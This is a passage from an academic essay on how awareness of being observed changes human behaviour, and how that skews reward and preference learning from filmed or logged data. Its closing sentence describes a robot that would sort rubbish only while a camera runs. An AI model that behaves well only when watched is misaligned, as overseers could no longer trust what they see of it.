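Refusing $2 is a crude way to teach, because the player can only say yes or no. People who can choose how to carry out a task have more ways to teach. A cook washes her hands after touching raw chicken even when she is alone, but when she is teaching a beginner, she may wash them slowly and hold them up. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) worked out how such a demonstration should differ from ordinary behavior and tested whether people's demonstrations differ in that way.

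Suppose a woman is walking across a kitchen to the cupboard, and a newcomer is trying to guess from her first steps whether she is going there or to the sink. She can take either of two equally short routes, one close to the sink and one along the far wall. If she just wants a plate, she takes each route half the time. The newcomer thinks someone going to the sink would start along the sink side 40 percent of the time, along the far wall 10 percent of the time, and some other way the remaining 50 percent. If he initially thinks both destinations are equally likely, he will be 56 percent sure that she wants the cupboard when she starts along the sink side (0.5 / 0.9), and 83 percent sure when she starts along the wall (0.5 / 0.6).

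A woman who wants the newcomer to learn where she is going should therefore prefer the wall. In the model, her chance of choosing a route when she is showing is:

P(route) = (observer's confidence in the right goal after that route)^α / (sum of the same quantity over all routes)

The exponent α measures how hard she tries to be understood. If she considers only these two routes, she takes the wall route 60 percent of the time when α is 1 and 88 percent of the time when it is 5. The model also predicts that when extra steps carry no penalty, people will double back to repeat an especially informative move.

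Ho and colleagues tested this in two online experiments with about 60 people each. In the first, participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and others for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. In the second, participants crossed a grid of orange, purple and cyan squares, each of which either was harmless or took away two points. Some just did the task, while others knew that a partner would watch and then apply what they had learned to a different grid.

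| Average per participant | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Routes that made the goal clearer (out of 3) | 1.05 | 1.82 |
| Trials with a swerving route to the corner goal | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| Visits to colored rather than white squares, after the first colored one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a square already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

The model hadn't predicted the swerving. Ho and colleagues suggest that people swerved to signal that they were heading directly for the goal. The printed standard errors for returning to a square imply a test result about twice as strong as the one in the paper, but the difference in returning is statistically significant either way.

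In the second experiment, people who were showing took detours but won as many points as people who were doing, so the experiment doesn't show how far people would go out of their way if each extra step were tiring or expensive. The participants also thought they were teaching another person, and their bonus depended on it. Someone who only knows that a device is logging her route has less reason to make it instructive.

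Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which didn't account for the possibility that people were teaching. It recovered the true value of the squares more accurately from the routes of people who were teaching than from those of people who were just doing the task. Someone who is only trying to walk efficiently may never touch the purple squares, which leaves their value unknown, but a teacher crosses them on purpose to show that they're safe.

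That advantage depended partly on a restriction: Ho and colleagues didn't let the algorithm assign a value above zero to any square except the goal. Otherwise, the algorithm might have inferred that someone who stepped back and forth between purple and orange enjoyed doing so, and a robot trained on her route might have paced back and forth too. Showing can be better data than doing if the learner starts with roughly correct assumptions about what kinds of thing people could want.

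### Steering a recommender

Users of music and video services also teach an algorithm, but mainly for their own benefit. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a user chooses her responses to maximize her total enjoyment, now and later. Suppose a cat video would give her 1 unit of enjoyment. If she watches it, she expects the next ten videos to be about cats too and to be worth 0.3 each, for a total of 4. If she skips it, she expects ten mixed videos worth 0.5 each, for a total of 5. So she skips a video she would have liked. Companies usually assume that a click depends only on the video, so the service records that she isn't interested.

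To test whether people act differently when they know an algorithm is learning from them, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analyzed data from 657 participants, who each used it for two five-minute sessions. At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that they would receive personal recommendations afterwards, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. In the first session, everyone behaved as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to their likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and gave the rest no new information. The player actually chose songs at random, so any average difference between groups came from what they believed.

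Participants who thought likes and dislikes counted most used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who thought listening time counted most. Those who expected personal recommendations also behaved differently from those who didn't, on almost every measure. Cen and colleagues argue that wanting to please the researchers can't be the main cause, because participants' behavior depended on whether they stood to benefit.

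Cen and colleagues, however, found no significant interaction between information about the buttons and the prospect of getting recommendations. If people press "like" to get better recommendations, the information should have made a bigger difference to those who were going to get them. Cen and colleagues point out that people may steer algorithms from habit even when they gain nothing by it, which could explain the result. But participants who hear that the algorithm gives weight to likes may also press the button because that seems to be what the study is for.

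More likes don't necessarily make the record misleading, either. If someone who usually presses the like button for only two of the five songs she enjoys starts pressing it for all five, the service learns more about her taste. The record becomes less accurate when she ignores songs she enjoys. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they tried to influence algorithms in daily life. Some ignored things they enjoyed to avoid being shown too many of them, browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods. The question gave examples of such tricks, which may have encouraged people to say yes, so the share is uncertain.

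### Photographers who stopped uploading

People can also refuse to supply the data. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) studied Unsplash, a website where photographers let anyone use their pictures for free. In summer 2020, the site released a dataset of 25,000 pictures that companies could use to train AI. Photographers with a picture in the dataset left the site at a higher rate than others, and those who stayed uploaded about 40 percent fewer pictures a month. Professionals and successful photographers reacted most strongly.

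Unsplash's staff chose nature photographs that the site's editors had already featured, so the photographers were better than average. But the database query that selected the pictures didn't rank them, and Peukert and colleagues found that their order in the dataset was unrelated to their popularity or age. Inclusion was therefore partly luck among photographers with suitable pictures, although those with more such pictures had a greater chance. Unsplash also released a dataset of its whole collection for noncommercial research, so the comparison group had some exposure too. This would tend to make the measured effect too small.

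The photographers' activity on Instagram showed no similar decline, so they were avoiding Unsplash rather than giving up photography. The effect on Unsplash grew when the public learned about more capable AI image generators, and it was almost twice as large for people with several pictures in the dataset. Both patterns suggest that the photographers saw AI as a threat to their income, a different motive from that of the players who gave up a few cents to make an AI fairer.

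### Filmed hands and logged office work

Some companies now film workers' hands to train robots, or log what office staff do on their computers to train software agents. No published study appears to have measured whether these workers behave differently as a result. The experiments on games and music players are a poor substitute for such a study, because their participants had no boss and could leave after a few minutes without losing a job.

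A worker filmed folding shirts to train a robot has several motives that the experiments studied separately. He may want to demonstrate the job well, and so fold more neatly and slowly than usual. If his supervisor can see the footage, he may follow the official method even when he knows a quicker one, like the workers in the Chinese phone factory. If he expects the robot to replace him, he has a reason to keep his best tricks to himself. How the company pays him could matter as much as these motives, since he would earn more by working slowly if paid for each hour of footage, or by rushing if paid for each shirt. He may also stop thinking about the camera after a few days, as some people who wear one all day say they do.

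The photographers could stop uploading, but a worker may not be able to refuse the camera without losing his job. If companies let staff opt out, they would get footage from those who mind least, while filming everyone would include workers who may hold back. A company could test how much the purpose of the footage affects how people work by filming only workers who agree, reminding a random half of them each morning that they are training a robot, and comparing the two groups' speed and the number of badly folded shirts that shops send back.

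## What a reward learner infers from behavior under observation

Once a company has filmed people folding shirts, its learning system still has to turn the footage into a reward. To do that, it needs a rule that connects what people want with what they do. A common one is Boltzmann choice, named after a physicist, in which the chance of an action rises with its reward:

P(a) = exp(R(a) / T) / (sum of exp(R / T) over all available actions)

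R(a) is the reward of action a. T is the temperature, which measures how erratic people are. When T is close to zero they nearly always take the best action, and when it is very high they choose almost at random. If there are only two actions and T is 1, the rule becomes:

logit P = ΔR

ΔR is the reward of the first action minus that of the second. The logit of P is ln(P / (1 − P)), the logarithm of the odds. A ΔR of 0 gives a 50 percent chance of the first action, and a ΔR of 1 gives 73 percent.

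Suppose a town films the bins behind an apartment block so that a learner can work out whether the residents like sorting their rubbish. To allow for the camera, the rule needs an audience term:

logit P = ΔR + o × ΔA

Here o is awareness of recording, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). ΔA is the extra reward that sorting brings a fully aware person because others may learn of it. In Bénabou and Tirole's model this would depend on what the neighbors infer from the act, but here it is a fixed number. Say that sorting is a mild nuisance (ΔR = −0.4) and the neighbors approve of it (ΔA = 1.4). A learner that ignores o treats the logit of whatever share it sees as ΔR:

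| Who is on film | Share who sort | ΔR inferred by a learner that ignores o |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware people | 40% | −0.4 |
| Half unaware people, half fully aware | 57% | +0.27 |
| Fully aware people | 73% | +1.0 |

When everyone on film is fully aware of being recorded, the learner gets the sign of the reward wrong and infers that residents enjoy a chore they would rather skip. More footage of the same kind makes it more confident in this error. With these numbers, adding unaware people to the data corrects the sign only if fewer than 30 percent of the people on film are fully aware.

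### Recordings at one level, or two

When residents are fully aware of being observed, the recordings show only that ΔR + ΔA = 1.0. The residents could dislike sorting but want approval (ΔR = −0.4, ΔA = 1.4), like sorting and not care who sees (1.0 and 0), or love sorting even though the neighbors sneer (2.5 and −1.5). In all three cases, they sort 73 percent of the time. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general principle that if two rewards lead to the same behavior, no method can tell them apart from that behavior alone. The learner also gets no warning when its model of behavior is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that such a learner still arrives at a well-defined reward, which need not be the person's own.

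The learner can separate ΔR from the audience term with data from a second level of awareness. At o = 0.5 the logit is −0.4 + 0.7 = 0.3, so 57 percent of people sort. Moving from half to full awareness raises the logit by 0.7, so the audience term at full awareness must be twice that, 1.4. Subtracting 1.4 from the full-awareness logit of 1.0 gives the correct ΔR of −0.4.

This calculation assumes that the effect grows in a straight line. It may not, since someone who half remembers the camera may already be on her best behavior. If the effect reaches its full size by o = 0.5, people sort 73 percent of the time at both levels. The learner then sees no difference, concludes that nobody cares about the camera, and returns to +1.0. More generally, if half awareness produces a share s of the full effect, the learner's estimate is:

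estimated ΔR = ΔR + (2s − 1) × ΔA

The estimate is right when s is 0.5. It turns positive once s passes about 0.64, so a moderate curve is enough to reverse the sign. Mislabeling the recordings can also reverse it. If people whom the learner counts as half aware are really at 0.7, the learner's estimate is +0.16 even though the effect is a straight line.

Recording at a third level of observation gives the learner some protection against assuming the wrong shape for the effect. At o = 0.25, a straight line predicts that 49 percent of people will sort. If the effect instead rises steadily and is complete by 0.5, the prediction is 57 percent. But the learner still has to extrapolate to zero, where it has no recordings. It would do better with an unobtrusive measure, such as the weight of sorted and unsorted waste from similar blocks without cameras.

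*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave uncertainty about a reward that only feedback from other environments can resolve. The paper's environments differ in what actions lead to, whereas a camera also changes what people are trying to achieve. The result supports collecting data under varied conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that data from a few levels of awareness of being observed will be enough to identify the reward.

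### What could stand in for awareness

To use any of this, the learner needs a value for o, which silent video rarely provides. A glance at the lens suggests that someone has noticed the camera, but the lack of one proves little, and any remarks about the camera go unrecorded. A camera on a worker's head doesn't film his face. The learner also can't treat careful sorting as a sign of awareness, because that would assume the effect it is trying to measure.

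Developers can, however, record some facts about the circumstances:

| Stand-in for o | Why it might help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How visible the camera is | People rarely react to a device they haven't noticed | They may overlook an obvious camera or suspect a hidden one |
| Consent terms | They tell people who will see the footage and why | Many people don't read them |
| Time since recording began | Awareness often fades | It can return whenever someone has something to hide |
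| Randomized notices | Reminded and unreminded people are otherwise alike | Nobody knows exactly how far a notice raises awareness |

Consent terms can also change ΔA. Workers who learn that their supervisor will watch the footage have a different audience from workers who learn that only software will process it, even if both groups are equally aware of the camera. ΔA can also change over time. A reaction may fade because the audience matters less, even though people are still highly aware of being observed, as with the Tanzanian doctors.

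Randomized notices are the most useful of the four because they change awareness without changing who is recorded. Suppose the town puts up a reminder about the camera on randomly chosen days, and sorting rises from 57 to 66 percent, which raises the logit from 0.3 to 0.65. If the notice raised o from 0.5 to 0.75, then ΔA is 0.35 / 0.25 = 1.4 and ΔR is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. If it raised o from 0.2 to 0.45, ΔA is again 1.4, but ΔR is about zero. The experiment shows that the camera matters, but to estimate ΔR the learner also has to know how aware people were on ordinary days. The town could ask a few residents on their way back from the bins whether they had been thinking about the camera, but the question would make them aware of it the next day.

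The bounding method of de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth avoids a similar problem by shifting people's guesses in both directions. A notice can only raise awareness, so it gives no lower limit.

### Errors a learner can survive

Every learner uses a simplified model of people, so some error is inevitable. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show which errors the standard models can tolerate. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice will find the best course of action if people take the best action in each situation more often than any other. It will rank every course of action correctly only if its sole mistake is the temperature. A learner that assumes people always act optimally can't tolerate any error.

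*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a mistake about temperature only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward, which makes it fairly harmless. If a camera flusters the residents enough to double their temperature, the share who sort rises from 40 to 45 percent, and the learner infers a reward of −0.2 instead of −0.4. The share never passes 50 percent, however flustered they get, so the sign stays right. The typist on the French keyboard is a worse case, because an audience may make her hit the wrong key more often than the right one.

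The audience term in the example fails even the looser condition, because fully aware people mostly sort although they would rather not. A weaker audience term can pass the looser condition and fail the stricter one. Suppose a woman dislikes sorting (−0.4) more than rinsing jars (−0.2). Being seen sorting is worth 0.3 to her, but nobody notices whether she rinses jars. From film of her, the learner infers −0.1 for sorting and −0.2 for rinsing. It is right that she would rather do neither, but if the town requires residents to do one of them, it will choose sorting, even though she minds sorting more than rinsing.

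Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward, a tiny change in behavior can make the learner infer a completely wrong reward. Their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent, so the result is less serious than it sounds. If ΔR is −0.05, an audience term of 0.1 only raises the share who sort from 49 to 51 percent, but it reverses the sign of the inferred ΔR. Skalse and Abate think such cases are unlikely and suggest excluding them. Someone who barely cares about sorting also loses little if the learner gets the sign wrong.

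Their results on new environments are more troubling. No standard model can guarantee that a reward learned in one environment will lead to the best action in another where actions have even slightly different consequences. The learner often can't tell whether someone values an action or what it leads to. Suppose a neighbor thanks people about half the times they sort. Someone who values sorting itself at 1 and someone who values each thank-you at 2 expect the same benefit, so they act alike. Then the neighbor takes a job with long hours and thanks people only a tenth of the time. Sorting is still worth 1 to the first person but only 0.2 to the second, so if it takes 0.5 worth of effort, only the first person keeps sorting.

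These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often real learners make serious errors. Skalse and Abate cite an empirical study by Chan and colleagues (2021), which found that wrong models of behavior can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduce them. They cite another by Freedman and colleagues (2020), in which a learner that was wrong about people's options sometimes failed catastrophically. A camera can cause the same mistake if some residents carry unsorted bags to a dumpster around the corner, because the learner then sees only the bags that people were willing to have filmed.

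### Ratings from people who may or may not remember

Developers who train chatbots on people's choices between two answers usually fit the same logit rule, with a score for each answer in place of a reward. If o is unrecorded, it is what *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls a "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data. The paper proves that standard preference learning combines hidden contexts by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) draws the same connection for an idealized learner with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer.

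Under a Borda count, a strong preference can lose to a weaker one that more people hold. Suppose 40 percent of raters have forgotten that anyone will see their ratings and prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one by 4 units, while the other 60 percent remember and prefer the tactful answer by 2. On average, the raters prefer the blunt answer by 0.4 units, but it wins only 46 percent of comparisons, so the learner gives the tactful answer the higher score. The average also differs from the raters' private preference, because it includes the people who remembered. The learner can recover the private preference only if somebody recorded which raters were aware of being observed or varied their awareness on purpose.

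### Mistaking an ordinary walk for a lesson

The experiments on showing and doing raise a further question for a learner that doesn't know whether someone is teaching it. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse, treating a teacher as someone just going about her business or treating someone going about her business as a teacher. They model a teacher as a person who maximizes:

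ordinary reward + κ × (gain in the learner's belief in the right answer)

The weight κ measures how much she cares about teaching. The second part has the same form as an audience term, since it exists only because of who is watching.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and wants to find out whether it may also walk on the grass. When grass is allowed, a person who is just walking takes either route half the time, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. When grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement. The robot initially considers both possibilities equally likely, then sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes she is just walking, it becomes 67 percent sure that grass is forbidden (1 / 1.5). If it assumes she is a teacher, it becomes certain, since a teacher would have used the grass if she could. So when grass is allowed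 and she is just walking, a robot that assumes she is a teacher will wrongly become certain that grass is forbidden half the time.

Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that takes a teacher's behavior literally does at least as well as a robot that mistakes an ordinary person's behavior for teaching. A teacher adapts to a literal robot, so the robot does at least as well with her as with someone who isn't teaching. With someone who isn't teaching, the literal robot does at least as well as any other robot, because it is built for that case.

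On the routes of the 60 people who had crossed Ho and colleagues' colored grid, the literal robot inferred the reward at least as accurately as the teacher-expecting robot, even from people who were trying to teach. Its lead with those people was not statistically significant. One reason for the result is that people vary, and the teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70 percent of those asked to teach. In simulations, that mixture cut the teacher-expecting robot's accuracy to 90 percent and hardly affected the literal robot's, but it explains only part of the gap.

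A model that predicts behavior better can be worse at inferring what people want. Milli and Dragan construct a case with nine observations in which one model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that the other does. But it assigns the true goals a joint probability of 12.5 percent, compared with 14.8 percent for the other. Developers who choose a model of people by how well it predicts the behavior in their footage may therefore choose one that is worse at inferring goals.

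However, the advice to take people literally doesn't apply to every audience. The proof assumes that the person and the robot want the same outcome, so whatever she does for the robot's benefit helps it learn. Residents who sort for the neighbors aren't trying to help the learner, and taking them literally is what gave +1.0.

### Putting the audience into the model

One remedy is to estimate the audience term along with the reward. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) does something similar for other departures from ideal choice. Its model infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and tendency to overvalue the present from the same moves on a simple grid. Some moves have several good explanations. People asked to explain them gave a range of answers, and the model reproduces that range. A learner watching the bins could likewise report that people may like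 sorting or may like being seen to sort.

A learner that allows for the way people's awareness of being observed fades needs a separate o for each day instead of one for each person. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even the more realistic models of human error have left out this kind of change over time.

A more flexible learner infers both the reward and the model of behavior from a single stream of data. Skalse and Abate describe a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that if such a learner prefers explanations that are simple overall, some of the simplest will always be useless. The learner therefore needs additional information from another source.

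A reward learner may be unable to infer people's preferences from their choices if they care about what those choices reveal. Cummings, Echenique and Wierman (2014), in *The Empirical Implications of Privacy-Aware Choice*, imagine Alice, who prefers political blog a to b and c but knows that someone is logging what she reads. She may read b because she doesn't want her politics on record. Cummings and colleagues prove that even if she has a stable preference among the blogs and always prefers to reveal less, any choices she makes are compatible with any preference among the blogs, so an observer can't infer hers even by controlling which blogs she can choose from.

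The observer can infer more by assuming more. In the additive version, Alice's payoff is the value of the blog she reads minus a fixed penalty for each blog she reveals that she ranks below it. Some patterns of choice would refute this. Suppose adding blog y to a pair makes her switch from z to x, from w to z, and from x to w. The first switch means that the penalty for revealing a preference for z over y is larger than the penalty for revealing one for x over y. By the same reasoning, the other two switches mean that the penalty is larger for w than for z, and larger for x than for w. These three comparisons can't all be true. The equation for the bins is also additive, but it further assumes that the effect is proportional to o. That is why two levels of awareness were enough there, and why the answer depended so much on the effect being linear.

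Outside evidence about the size of the audience term can also help. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) estimates that refusing a fund-raiser at the door costs people $3.80 in social pressure when the charity is in their own state and $1.40 when it isn't. If similar studies put ΔA for sorting between 1.2 and 1.6, recordings of fully aware people would place ΔR between −0.6 and −0.2, so the learner could conclude that ΔR is negative. If the studies allowed anything from 0.5 to 2, ΔR could be anywhere from −1.0 to +0.5, and the learner should remain uncertain about its sign. The gap between the two charities also shows that an estimate from one setting may fit another poorly.

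### Whether unobserved conduct shows what people value

ΔR, the reward that guides people when nobody is watching, can be the wrong target for the learner, although the analysis so far assumes it is the right one. Nurses who skip hand cleaning on an empty ward may agree with the guidelines but be in a hurry or thinking about the next patient. The auditor then brings their conduct closer to their own values. A learner that subtracted the auditor's influence would wrongly infer that these nurses care little about whether they infect people.

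In other cases, people who know about a record merely comply. The Wikipedia readers, if Penney is right, avoided articles out of fear, not because they thought reading them was wrong. Alice gives up her favorite blog for a similar reason. Giving at the door can work this way too. Suppose a man values giving $5 to a local charity at $2. Giving leaves him $3 worse off, but the embarrassment of refusing would be as bad for him as losing $3.80, so he gives. A learner that didn't account for the fund-raiser's presence would infer that giving is worth at least $5 to him, but he would have preferred that nobody knock. DellaVigna and colleagues calculate that the fund-raising drives they studied left potential donors worse off on average.

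Behavior can't settle which kind of case a learner is looking at, even with perfect data at every level of awareness. Take two explanations of the bins. In the first, residents dislike sorting and comply when they remember the camera:

logit P = −0.4 + o × 1.4

In the second, they believe in sorting (+1.0), but laziness takes away 1.4 when they aren't thinking about it, and awareness of the camera cancels the laziness:

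logit P = 1.0 − (1 − o) × 1.4

Multiplying out the second equation gives the first, so the two groups sort equally often at every value of o from 0 to 1, and a hidden sensor would record the same counts for both. But a learner meant to act on the groups' values should help the second group sort and leave the first alone.

Many people are probably somewhere in between. If a share k of the camera's effect comes from overcoming laziness and the rest from compliance, the value they would endorse is −0.4 + k × 1.4, which is positive when k exceeds 29 percent. Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, found that public recognition motivated people in all their experiments on exercise and charity. But high performers gained a good deal from it while low performers lost, so the same rise in exercise can leave one person proud and another ashamed.

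### What asking people adds

The simplest way to tell endorsement from compliance is to ask residents, because counting their bags doesn't reveal their reasons. A resident can explain that she means to sort but forgets, or that she thinks sorting is pointless and does it to avoid a row with the man downstairs.

Someone who sorts her recycling because the neighbors approve may also tell an interviewer that she believes in recycling because she wants the interviewer's approval. Researchers can weaken this motive by making answers anonymous. They can also ask about the camera instead of recycling, since people may find it easier to admit that they dislike being filmed. People sometimes volunteer such opinions. For example, some Michigan voters phoned to refuse further letters about their neighbors' voting.

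A private reminder offers a partial check. Suppose residents get a message on their own phones on collection day, from an app that reports nothing to anyone, and sorting among people unaware of the camera rises from 40 to 62 percent. The logit goes from −0.4 to 0.5, so a reminder without an audience accounts for 0.9 of the camera's 1.4. This makes it more plausible that many residents had been forgetting, but it doesn't prove that they endorse sorting, because nagging also works on people who resent it. Letting residents turn the reminders off and counting how many do would be better evidence, provided nobody can see who has done so.

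### When filmed conduct is the right target

What the learner should infer depends on how the developer plans to use it. Skalse and Abate point out that a learner used only for imitation doesn't have to get people's true motives right. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches the compatible conclusion that if a nearby reward explains a somewhat mistaken expert's behavior, the learned reward transfers about as well as that behavior does. Patients would be better off with a hospital robot that cleaned its hands as often as a nurse does in front of an auditor than with one that copied a nurse nobody was watching.

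Filmed conduct is also the right data for predicting how people will act when filmed. If the town only wants to know how full the recycling truck will be after it puts cameras everywhere, +1.0 is enough, and separating the two terms would not improve the prediction. The developer needs data from other conditions to predict what people will do in those conditions, as when a car must predict the driver behind it.

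Logged choices are a poor guide, however, for a service that acts for one person in private. If Alice wants software to choose her reading and nobody else will see the list, her private choices are a better guide than her logged ones, and what she says she wants to read may be better still if she regrets half of what she clicks on. Public conduct can also reflect pressure that no developer should want to copy. The British fruit pickers held back in front of colleagues, so a robot that learned from them would be needlessly slow.

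Even with a perfect record of o, the developer has to choose one reward to make the robot behave consistently: −0.4 if the residents merely comply with the camera, +1.0 if the camera reminds them of something they believe in, or a value in between. A robot that received the whole equation as its own reward, including the audience term, would sort the rubbish when a camera was running and throw everything into one bin when it wasn't.
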